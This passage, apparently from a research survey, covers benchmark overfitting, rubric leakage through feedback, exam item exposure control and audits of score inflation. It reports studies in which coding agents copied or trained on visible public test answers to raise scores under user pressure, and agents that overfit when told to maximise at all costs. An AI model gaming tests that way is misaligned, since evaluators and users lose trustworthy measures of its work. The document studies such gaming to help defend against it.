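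A developer with several accounts can avoid part of this requirement by collecting separate replies on each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect against luck in the choice of questions by keeping the reported score close to what the model would get on fresh questions with the same kind of rubric and the same judge. They don't protect against a developer who has learned what the judge wrongly rewards, because the same tricks also work on fresh questions.

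### More than one way to be best

The Ladder works because its reply changes only when a submission sets a new record. Many evaluations report separate scores for several qualities, such as accuracy and safety, so a submission can set a record on one of them or on some weighted combination. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how large a test must be to track the best score under every possible weighting. For a small fixed number of qualities, the required size still grows with log k. Once the number of qualities is a sufficiently large multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, which removes the Ladder's advantage.

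They also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Each submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two existing models, and the attacker combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's total score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task whenever no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task.

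With separate task scores, the 90th percentile of the largest gap between scores on reused and fresh questions averaged 8.4 points, compared with 4.1 points with totals. The attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% with totals. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem would arise in ordinary development.

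### How often overfitting happens in practice

For years, the evidence from real competitions was reassuring. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test in two, shows competitors their scores on the public part and uses the private part for the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part would have raised competitors' public scores above their private ones.

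The two scores usually agreed closely, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. The best entries showed some signs of overfitting, but typically of less than one percentage point. The exceptions were mostly contests with very small tests or a public part that differed from the private one. One had only 90 public test cases, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

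One likely reason for the good results is that competitors mostly ignore small changes in their scores. Blum and Hardt point out that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Competitors' models also tend to make similar predictions, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) explains that this leaves them less room to exploit chance features of a test.

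Language model agents can run many more experiments than people, so the old results might not apply to them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using research agents based on Claude Opus. The agents developed machine-learning models for eight datasets and could query a hidden validation set as they worked. Some received full scores, and others learned only whether each model beat the previous best.

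Agents that received only one bit of feedback per attempt did as well as those that received full scores, or better. Bertran and colleagues also compressed the successful strategies into 32-token prompts and gave them to new agents that had no access to the validation set. Those agents largely matched the original results, so the strategies could not have depended on many details of the validation data. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

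*AIRA_2* (2026) also found little true overfitting by research agents. Earlier agents had seemed to do worse on fresh tests the longer they searched, which *AIRA_2* attributes to noisy evaluation. With more consistent evaluation, test results kept improving, though the paper says overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

An agent can still overfit to the feedback it receives when the sample is small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had results from six models and, for each method it tried, received only the average prediction error. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

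Rubric evaluations are often closer to this case than to a large Kaggle contest. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 cases, while *HelpBench* has 450 questions and *KWBench*, the test of unprompted problem-spotting, has 223. The reassuring studies also measured accuracy or prediction error against known answers, so they provide little evidence about a judge whose preferences a developer can learn and then satisfy on any question.

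### From comments to criteria

Comments can reveal the criteria themselves. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to reconstruct experts' criteria from the comments they attach to particular passages in a document. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a collection of comments and drafts a rubric that might explain them.
2. Using this rubric, a model predicts what the expert would say about each marked passage.
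3. A judge compares every prediction with the real comment.
4. A model revises the criteria that led to wrong predictions and adds any that seem to be missing.

After ten rounds, the researchers chose the version of the rubric that did best on a separate set of documents and tested it on new ones. A judge scored the predicted comments from 0 to 10 on whether they raised the same concern as the expert, at the same level of detail. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined version.

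Most of this improvement came from the seven of nine tasks in which a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric. In cybersecurity, for example, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. These artificial comments probably reflected the rubric more faithfully than a busy expert's remarks would. In the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays. The proposal scores varied so much between runs that their gain could be due to chance.

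The learned rubric for research proposals is still recognisable as marking criteria. Its nine items include claims without citations, research questions that are too broad, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. A capable model could have guessed most of these, which may be why the rubric improved predictions so little.

Yoshida and colleagues also measured how much a reconstructed rubric helps someone score better on the original. In six of the artificial tasks, a model revised poor drafts three times, and a judge counted how many more of the original criteria each draft met. The average gain was 3.41 criteria without a rubric, 4.03 with the first reconstruction and 4.30 with the refined one. The comments therefore added roughly one criterion to the gain, while most of the improvement came from revision alone.

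Simple comparisons can also be enough to produce a usable rubric. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 70 pairs of responses, marked to show which response people or another model had preferred, and had it write criteria to explain the choices. With these criteria, a small judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of how well judges recognise better responses. A version of the model trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%.

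Seventy preferences carry at most 70 bits, far too few to write out a rubric. But language models already know a great deal about what people generally like, and Qwen3-8B scored about 74% without the criteria. A few bits can therefore be enough to show which familiar criteria apply. They would help much less with a criterion the model would never have thought of.

### Asking for a better score

The instructions a developer gives an agent along with a score also matter. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the agent's score on a public test and asked for a better one. The agent's files contained the answers to the public test, but a second, private test stayed hidden.

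In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent used the public answers to raise its score, usually by copying them or training on them. More capable agents did this more often. In a task to find characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

The researchers then varied the user's tone on three tasks with four of the agents. The first exploit came in round 19.67 on average with mild requests such as "Nice improvement", and in round 4.08 with demands such as "This still is not enough!!!" Performance on the private test was also worse under the stronger pressure. The harshest messages, which included swearing, partly reversed the trend, with the first exploit in round 12.17 on average. Each setting had only 12 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

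Clear instructions greatly reduced exploitation of the answers. Under the usual demanding prompt, all 12 runs exploited them. A reminder to treat the answers as a held-out test reduced this to 9 runs, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. The difference is large enough to take seriously even with so few runs.

These agents could read the answers, so they didn't need to infer anything from the scores. Hiding the answers prevents copying, but a user who keeps demanding a higher score still gives the agent a reason to look for other shortcuts. Chen and colleagues did not test how far agents would get with scores alone.

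### Choosing what to return

The table compares the options for ten criteria of equal weight. The second column shows the most information that one reply about one answer can carry.

| Feedback | Limit | What it gives away | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | Nothing | Cannot tell whether a change helped |
| Whether the answer beat the previous best | 1 bit | Which changes produced a clear gain | Choose between versions |
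| Total rounded to low, middle or high | 1.6 bits | Large effects, and small ones near a boundary | See roughly how good an answer is |
| Exact total | 3.5 bits | The weights, after enough varied attempts | Measure small improvements |
| Ten verdicts without the criteria | 10 bits | Which changes affect which criterion | Find separate weaknesses, with some guesswork |
| Written comments | No fixed limit | Often the criterion itself | Correct a specific fault |

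If a developer only needs to choose the better of two versions, exact totals seem to add little. Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse when they received one bit per attempt, although the tests were large and had no rubrics. Reporting only clear improvements therefore sacrifices less useful feedback than the drop from 3.5 bits to 1 might suggest. It is a bigger problem for a developer whose model has stopped improving, because getting the same reply each time gives no clue about what to change.

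Verdicts and comments are much better for finding faults, and they led to some real improvements by the coding agents that rebuilt Microsoft's data table. But detailed feedback can also reveal the answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on a program that matches recordings of Quran recitation to the text. A report on the program's failures listed the expected answers, so the researchers could not tell whether an agent had found a better method or memorised the test. For their second study, they removed the answers from the report and scored the finished programs on recordings that the agents had never worked with.

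A possible compromise is to give comments on separate practice questions. The developer can then correct faults without learning the facts that the scored questions require, though the comments would still reveal any criteria that the two sets share.

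## Repeated use and the control of exposure

Scores and comments reveal criteria indirectly, over many attempts. A developer who has seen the questions or the rubric has much less to work out, and every reuse gives someone another chance to see them. Testing companies faced this problem in the 1990s, when they began moving exams from paper to computers.

A testing company can limit how often it reuses each version of a paper exam and how often a candidate may retake it. Stocking (1993) explains in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* that computerised tests need other methods, because people can take them continually and the pools of questions are large and expensive to produce. The company has to keep using the same pool, and candidates who have seen a question can pass it on.

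### Why adaptive tests wear out their best questions

Many of these exams were adaptive, meaning that the software chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. The software updates its estimate of the candidate's ability after each answer, then usually picks the unused question that provides the most information at that level. Strong candidates don't waste time on easy questions, so an adaptive test can be about half as long as a paper one.

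In a common statistical model, the information a question provides is

**information = a² × P × (1 − P)**

where P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. If P is 0.5, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information, and a question with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25. The sharper question is still the better choice when the candidate has a 90% chance of getting it right (0.36 units). The software therefore keeps returning to a small set of very good questions. Every candidate also starts with the same estimated ability, so without some randomness they would all get the same first question.

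A question's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. The average rate across a pool is the length of the test divided by the size of the pool, but individual rates can be very uneven. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002) describes a simulation of a 50-question adaptive version of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with a pool of 753 questions. The average question appeared in about 7% of tests, but 38 questions and shared reading passages appeared in 70% of tests on average.

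### Memorising the GRE

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the GRE, the American exam for graduate school applicants, in November 1993. The exam used a single pool of questions until October 1994, then switched to a second. In the second half of 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the exam. Eighteen of them took it with questions from the second pool, over about six weeks, and reported the questions they could remember.

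Kaplan's staff collected about 200 questions, according to the court opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd.* (Motz, 1997). *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported Kaplan's claim that its staff had gathered 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. If both figures are right, the pool contained only about 250 to 290 questions.

Kaplan's GRE director said that he had told people to remember what they could and had not assigned anyone a particular part of the test. A better organised group might therefore have collected more. But Kaplan was publicising the flaw and had an interest in making it look easy to exploit, and Motz thought its statements to the press arguably understated how organised the effort had been.

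A year before the launch, two ETS test developers warned that people might memorise different parts of the pool and combine them, according to court documents cited in *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. After Kaplan's demonstration, ETS suspended the test for a week, offered it on fewer days and began rotating several pools. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Education Week reported that Kaplan settled in 1998 by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

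In 1994 the president of ETS said there was no evidence of compromised results, but by 2002 ETS had found websites in China and Korea where candidates posted questions they had memorised. Average GRE scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) in The Dartmouth, a student newspaper. ETS examined scores from 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. Government Technology reported that the sharp increase was only in the verbal part of the exam.

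ETS would not reveal when the answers appeared online or when scores began to rise, so outsiders could not check whether the timing matched. Better teaching or a change in who took the test might also have raised the average, but it is hard to explain by better teaching why American graduate deans had already complained that some applicants' English was much worse than they expected from the scores.

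ETS went back to paper tests in the four places. It promised to retire each paper test after using it, according to *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice from China's education network, CERNET. ETS then planned a longer, non-adaptive GRE that would use each question only once and start at the same moment worldwide, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test*. It abandoned the plan in 2007, after four years and $12 million, because it could not find enough seats and test centres, The Harvard Crimson reported. A GRE taken entirely on computer returned to the four places in August 2011, according to The Korea Times (2011).

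### The Sympson-Hetter method

If a company can't afford to use each question only once, it can at least limit how many candidates see it. Methods based on a 1985 proposal by Sympson and Hetter had become the industry standard by 2002, according to van der Linden and Veldkamp. The basic idea is to separate the software's choice of a question from the decision to show it:

**exposure rate = chance that the software selects the question × k**

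Here k is the chance that the candidate actually gets the question once the software has selected it. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe how a company finds and uses these values:

1. The company chooses a ceiling for the exposure rate, such as 0.2.
2. It simulates a large number of tests and counts how often the software selects each question.
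3. If the software selects a question more often than the ceiling allows, the company sets k to the ceiling divided by the selection rate. Otherwise, k is 1.
4. The company repeats the simulation with the new values and adjusts them until no question exceeds the ceiling.
5. In the real test, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time it selects a question. If the number is no higher than k, the candidate gets the question. If it is higher, the software sets that question aside for the rest of the test and tries the next best one.

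Suppose the software selects a question for 80% of candidates. With a ceiling of 0.2, k is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The 60% of candidates who no longer get the question must get another one at that point. If the next best question had a selection rate of 15%, its rate could rise to as much as 75%, and its own k would have to fall from 1 to about 0.27. Each restriction causes the software to select other questions more often, so one simulation isn't enough. The company must also start again if it changes the pool or if the mix of candidates changes substantially.

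An overall ceiling can still leave a question overexposed in one group. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, cites a simulation in which a very hard question appeared in 20% of all tests but in nearly 100% of those taken by the most able candidates. Friends who swap questions may well be of similar ability, so the 20% overall rate would do little to keep the question secret from them. Later versions of the method set a separate k for each level of ability.

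### Three other ways to spread the load

Randomesque selection avoids most of the simulation work. At every step, the software picks a question at random from a small group of the most informative ones. In simulations by Davis, groups of six worked well, but groups of three did not reduce exposure enough.

A second method, a-stratification, sorts the pool by discrimination and saves the most discriminating questions for last. Early in a test, the estimate of a candidate's ability is still rough, so a highly discriminating question may be aimed at the wrong level. Using less discriminating questions first loses relatively little precision and gives every part of the pool some use.

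Van der Linden and Veldkamp's own method holds a lottery before the test instead of during it. For each candidate, the software makes some of the heavily used questions ineligible and builds the test from the rest. It then updates each question's chance of being eligible for the next candidate. As long as the remaining questions are sufficient for a complete test, the rule is

**next chance = ceiling × share of candidates for whom the question was eligible ÷ share who received it**

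with a maximum of 1. If a question has been eligible for everyone, half of the candidates have received it and the ceiling is 0.25, its next chance is 0.25 × 1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. The rule corrects itself during normal testing, so the company doesn't need to run simulations first.

| Method | Enforces a ceiling | Cost in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sympson-Hetter | Yes | Differs between simulations; greater than for a-stratification in one |
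| Randomesque selection | No | Small enough for Davis to favour it |
| a-stratification | No | Usually slight; a few extra questions can make up for it |
| Ineligibility constraints | Yes | Negligible in the LSAT simulation |

These results come from different pools and scoring models, so they don't provide a firm ranking. Davis, for instance, found that a-stratification performed poorly on every measure, while other researchers reported good results. The LSAT result is the clearest. No exposure rate exceeded the 0.25 ceiling by more than 0.01, the rates had settled after 1,000 simulated candidates, and the errors in the ability estimates hardly changed. Van der Linden and Choi (2020), in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, later made the method respond faster and allowed for uncertainty about a candidate's ability.

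Limiting exposure reduces precision only slightly when a pool contains many questions that are nearly as good as the ones chosen most often, but the loss grows as the limits tighten. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* (2005) reports that precision fell under a strict limit on how many questions two candidates could have in common. No method can push every exposure rate below the average for the pool, so a company that wants much lower rates has to write more questions or shorten the test.

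### What a group can collect

Even perfectly even use does not protect a pool for long if people cooperate. Suppose a pool has 400 questions and each test draws 40 of them at random. A given question has a 90% chance of staying out of any one test, so the share of the pool that a group has seen after s sittings is, on average,

**1 − 0.9ˢ**

Ten sittings reveal about 65% of the pool, 20 reveal about 88%, and 44 reveal 99%. The group needs about twice as many sittings to reach the same share if the company doubles the pool to 800 questions, or if each person remembers only half the questions.

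Uneven use makes matters worse in a way this formula doesn't capture. Suppose the software draws 35 of the 40 questions from a favoured set of 50 and the other 5 from the remaining 350. Ten sittings now reveal only about 24% of the pool, compared with 65% under even use. But the group has seen nearly all of the 50 favourites, so the next candidate will recognise about 36 of the 40 questions on the test, instead of about 26. A company that tracks only how much of its pool has leaked could badly underestimate how many questions the next candidate will recognise.

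### Finding and retiring exposed questions

ETS detected the 2002 problem from average scores and complaints, after much of the damage had been done. A testing company can also monitor individual questions. When candidates know a question in advance, more of them answer it correctly than its recorded difficulty predicts. Georgiadou and colleagues mention work by Han and Hambleton on statistics that detect such changes.

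Suppose candidates of a certain ability normally get a question right half the time, and 10% of them now know the answer beforehand. The share of correct answers should rise to 0.9 × 50% + 10%, or 55%. With 400 candidates, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the 5-point rise would just reach a threshold of two standard errors, but only after 400 people had seen the question. If the company checks 400 sound questions against that threshold, it should expect to wrongly flag about nine as too easy. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but leave leaked questions in use for longer.

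A company can remove a question it suspects has leaked. Under the Sympson-Hetter method, removal changes how often the other questions are used, so the company has to take the pool out of use and recalculate the values of k. With ineligibility constraints, the exposure rates adjust automatically. Van der Linden and Veldkamp also suggest retiring questions after a set number of uses, without waiting for evidence of a leak, and setting lower ceilings for questions that are easy to memorise or for places where leaks are more likely.

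Monitoring individual questions works much less well for AI benchmarks because they test too few models. Among the 18 models in *HelpBench*, a shift from 50% to 55% in the share that meet a criterion would be undetectable, since each model accounts for nearly 6 points. Collecting many answers from each model doesn't solve this, because repeated answers from a model that has learned a criterion all reflect the same leak.

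### When the test-taker is a model

GRE candidates saw a small part of the pool and forgot much of it. A fixed benchmark usually gives every model every question, so each question has an exposure rate of 1, and a company that logs what its servers receive can collect them all in one run. Drawing 40 questions at random from 400 for each evaluation would slow this only a little, since a developer who submitted ten versions of a model would log about 65% of the pool.

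Those logs contain the questions and the model's answers, but not the criteria. A developer who has the questions could still hire experts to write ideal answers, or have a model draft rubrics for them. Model-drafted rubrics would help only partly, since models often miss the less obvious criteria, as Zhang and colleagues found with *RubricBench*. Keeping the criteria off the generator's servers therefore has some value even when the questions are no longer secret.

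Publication removes that protection. Developers may train on published rubrics deliberately, or by accident when they collect text from the web. Datasets can also share questions, as ResearchQA and the training data for *Rubric Dropout* did. Models with search tools can look up published answers during a test. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in one company's evaluation, blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%.

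Criteria that recur in every rubric, such as those for delivery in *HelpBench*, have an exposure rate of 1 however often the questions change. Rotating them would give only limited protection against leaks. If an evaluator wrote 20 criteria about delivery and used five of them, chosen at random, for each question, each criterion would have an exposure rate of 0.25 per rubric, but ten leaked rubrics would reveal about 94% of the list. Rotation is still useful for stopping a model from optimising for five particular preferences, since a developer would have to prepare for all 20. Preparing for all 20 may be harmless or even welcome when the criteria describe things that every answer should do, but it is a problem if a model can satisfy them with superficial habits.

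In an adaptive test, the strongest models would tend to get the same few hard questions, just as the most able candidates did in the simulation that Kelly cites. A few companies build those models, and each could submit many versions. The evaluator would therefore need to control exposure separately for the strongest models, and probably for each company too.

ETS planned to use each question only once, but the plan failed because hundreds of thousands of people could not all take the test at the same time. Model evaluators don't have this problem, so they could test all the current models on new questions in a day and then retire those questions. They would still have to pay for new questions and rubrics, which are slow to write when each rubric needs an expert.

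### A game between evaluator and developer

Exposure control is meant to stop test-takers from learning particular questions. A developer can also learn what kinds of task an evaluator tends to choose. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game.

In the game, a finite collection of tasks matters to society, and each task has a weight for its relevance, such as how often people need it. A task may be a single prompt or a whole benchmark. The evaluator knows about some of the tasks, and the developer may know about others. The evaluator wants a model that does well on the whole collection, weighted by relevance, while the developer wants a high score. A round has three stages:

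1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead keeps the list private and draws one task from it at random, the developer gets the best expected score by improving the model's average over all the tasks that might be on the list, weighted by how likely each one seems. This can encourage work even on tasks the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer thinks they might come up.

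How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Let B be the largest difference between any two models' scores on any task. In one round, the loss to society from the developer's choice, compared with the best possible model, is at most

**4B × TV(relevance, belief)**

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Suppose ten tasks are equally relevant, but the developer is sure that one will never appear and considers the other nine equally likely. The neglected task contributes a difference of 0.1 and the other nine together contribute another 0.1, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.4B. If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities exactly, the loss is zero.

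This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. The limit is also looser than necessary, because the proof includes a factor of two that a standard version of the same argument doesn't need. In the example, a limit of 0.2B would hold.

### Learning the evaluator's habits

A score based on one task is too noisy to be useful, so the evaluator will usually draw several. Truong and colleagues consider an evaluator who draws k tasks in each round and reveals them afterwards. They assume that the developer knows about every task that matters and starts with beliefs that match society's priorities. After each round, the developer shifts those beliefs towards the tasks that have actually appeared. With |F| tasks in the whole collection, the loss after t rounds is at most

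**4B × kt ÷ (kt + |F|)**

The fraction is the weight that the developer puts on the observed tasks. The rest stays on the original beliefs, which count for as much as |F| observations. With 1,000 tasks and four rounds, the choice of k makes a large difference:

| Tasks revealed per round | Weight on observed tasks | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 ÷ 1,200, or 17% | 0.67B |
| 10 | 40 ÷ 1,040, or 4% | 0.15B |

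A score based on 10 tasks has about five times the variance of one based on 50, because the variance of an average is roughly the variance of a single task's score divided by the number of tasks. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 9 points with 10 tasks and about 4 with 50. Many differences between leading models are smaller than either figure. Giving all the models the same tasks would help with comparisons, since some of the luck in the draw affects every model in the same way.

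The formula should not be used to set a timetable. No loss can exceed B, so the limit is uninformative once kt passes a third of |F|, which takes seven rounds of 50 tasks each. How fast the limit grows also depends on how firmly the developer holds its original beliefs. If those beliefs carried the weight of 100 observations instead of 1,000, the limit would reach 1.14B after four rounds of 10 tasks. Real developers also don't start with society's priorities, and nobody knows how many tasks matter.

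Truong and colleagues simulated this loss using 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They described each question by the mix of eight underlying skills it required and gave the evaluator only questions that involved four of them. Over 200 rounds, the loss grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks, as the theory predicts, but it peaked at about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the limit. The simulation gives little reason to fear a large loss, at least when the same underlying skills help with many tasks.

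### Fresh tasks with the same gaps

A common response to leaks is to replace old tasks with new ones of the same kind. This stops a model from benefiting from memorised answers, but the developer can still learn which kinds of task appear. If an evaluator's questions require only four of eight skills, replacing the questions every month still leaves the other four untested. At first, the developer may work on all eight because any of them might appear. After a year without a question on the other four, it has good reason to stop working on them. American states had the same problem when they wrote new test questions each year but kept leaving out the same parts of the curriculum.

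Truong and colleagues' remedy is for the evaluator to change the mix of tasks as well as the tasks themselves. In each round, the evaluator finds something it has neglected and moves a share ρ of its attention there. In their model, the evaluator is more likely to find larger gaps because users complain more about serious failures. The original bias is multiplied by (1 − ρ) each round, so after ten rounds about 35% of it remains if ρ is 0.1, and about 11% if ρ is 0.2. Some error always remains because each correction overshoots in places. When the evaluator made these corrections in the simulation, the loss rose at first and then fell, and it fell sooner when the corrections were larger.

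Faster correction also lets the evaluator reveal more, because what the developer has learned soon goes out of date. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round by adding the variance of the score to the limit on the loss. For 1,000 tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and task scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives only about three tasks per round. The standard error would then be 17 percentage points, which is too large for any leaderboard. The formula weights variance and loss equally, but an evaluator who needs to rank similar models would have to give variance much more weight.

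Finding the gaps is probably the hardest part. Users complain about failures they notice, so a wrong but convincing answer may never be reported. Adding tasks is also slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large collection of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

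## Audit tests that show whether scores can still be trusted

Limiting exposure slows leaks, but evaluators still won't know how much has already leaked or what developers have worked out. An audit tests whether preparation has affected the scores. If a model or a class of pupils has really improved, the improvement should also appear on another measure of the same domain, one that nobody has prepared for.

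Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains that if a score supports conclusions about a whole domain, gains on one test should carry over to another that samples the same domain and has similar aims. The American comparisons of state tests with NAEP relied on this argument.

Scores on two tests can also diverge for other reasons. One test may match the curriculum better, so pupils improve more on it even if no teacher has ever looked at a past paper. Koretz accepts that most studies can't separate the possible causes, but he argues that inflation is likely when the gap is large enough and the tests have very similar aims.

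People disagree about how closely the two gains should match. After the No Child Left Behind Act made sanctions for low scores part of federal policy, the board that oversees NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel decided that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that standard, a 1-point rise on NAEP could confirm a 20-point rise on a state test. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the state test with what pupils were supposed to learn. If pupils can solve a problem only in the format their state prefers, that format contributes to the score inflation, so it doesn't justify the gap between the two gains.

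Koretz found that score inflation varies systematically between types of pupils and schools, so it can distort rankings. Rankings would stay correct if inflation affected everyone equally, as he acknowledges for rankings of teachers.

### Separate audit tests

The simplest audit is a second test with little riding on it. Koretz and Béguin list several problems with this approach:

- A suitable test may not exist. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, and not every year.
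- The second test may cover somewhat different content, and people can argue about whether it is a fair check.
- The two tests usually have different scales, so a gain of 10 points on one may not equal a gain of 10 points on the other.
- Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. This matters less for trends than for single results, because a constant lack of effort cancels out when researchers compare two years.
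- Schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and a test that samples schools may draw a different mix each year.

England's National Reference Test avoids some of these problems. Most pupils in England take exams called GCSEs at 16, and examiners base the grade boundaries partly on how earlier year groups performed. GCSE grades alone are therefore a poor guide to whether pupils as a whole have improved. Since 2017, a national sample of pupils has taken the reference test, in English or mathematics, a few weeks before the exams. The questions stay secret and largely the same from year to year, and neither the pupils nor their schools receive results. The exam regulator, Ofqual, can use the national figures as evidence when it oversees grading.

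Repeating the questions puts every year on the same scale, and testing only a sample limits how many people see them. The design depends on pupils making about the same effort each year and on the questions staying secret, because higher scores from a leaked question would look like an improvement in mathematics. Because the test follows the GCSE curriculum, it would probably miss a decline in anything the curriculum leaves out.

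A separate audit of an AI model has a similar problem with effort, though not because the model gets bored. A model that tries to guess what a grader will reward, as the o3 snapshots did, may guess differently when the audit looks unlike the usual test. Its two scores could then differ even though it is equally able to do both tasks.

### Audit items inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin instead propose a self-monitoring assessment, an ordinary high-stakes test with audit items mixed in. The same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day, with the same motivation. If they do much better on the familiar questions than on the audit items, or if the gap grows over time, the scores may be inflated.

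Content audit items test material that the ordinary questions leave out but that matters to the conclusion drawn from the scores. They can reveal reallocation, which is the shift of effort towards tested material. Style audit items test familiar material in an unfamiliar way, which can reveal coaching. For example, pupils can answer some Pythagorean questions by memorising 3:4:5, so Koretz and colleagues suggest an item that allows a calculator and asks for a side that isn't a whole number.

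Before writing such items, the designers have to decide what the score is supposed to mean. They then look for predictable patterns in old exam papers and scoring rubrics. Repeated features are easy to spot by comparing several papers. Omissions are harder to spot because the designer has to keep the whole subject in mind. Commercial preparation books can help, since they show which patterns teachers are likely to know about.

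Both kinds of audit would work with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with medical rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for including things. A content audit could use a separate criterion to check that an answer makes no false claims. A style audit could ask a question that needs no safety disclaimer and check that the trained model doesn't add one anyway.

Koretz and Béguin recommend pairing each audit item with an ordinary question that has the suspected pattern. Comparing two averages shows only that something has inflated the score, but comparing the paired items can show which habit did.

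### Estimating inflation

Suppose an evaluator grades a model on familiar criteria and audit criteria, then grades a later version in the same way.

| Criteria | Earlier version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Audit | 58% | 65% | 7 points |

The estimate is

**inflation = gain on familiar criteria − gain on audit criteria**

or 13 points here. It would be a mistake to use the later version's scores alone and report 15 points, because the audit criteria were already 2 points harder before anyone had prepared.

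The estimate combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If all the judgements are independent and each percentage rests on n of them, the 95% margin is

**1.96 × √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ n]**

With 200 judgements per percentage, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true inflation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 26 points. With 800, the margin is about 6.5 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the evaluator would need roughly 1,340 judgements per percentage, or more than 5,000 in all.

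Judgements about the same answer usually aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a question is likely to fail several criteria at once. Suppose the 200 judgements come from 20 answers with ten criteria each, and the correlation between verdicts on the same answer is 0.2. The sampling variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as large, and the margin grows from 13 points to about 22. Grading more answers on fewer criteria would narrow the margin. Giving both versions the same questions would also narrow it, because some of the luck in the choice of questions then cancels out.

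A small margin doesn't help if the two sets of criteria aren't comparable. Both have to belong to the same target domain, and genuine improvement has to raise scores on both by about the same amount. The judge also has to be equally accurate on both. If it misreads the new criteria, scores would look inflated when they aren't. If it has become easy to fool on the familiar criteria, the inflation is real. Finally, the audit criteria must be ones that no one has prepared for. Otherwise, part of the gain on them is inflated too, and the estimate of inflation is too low.

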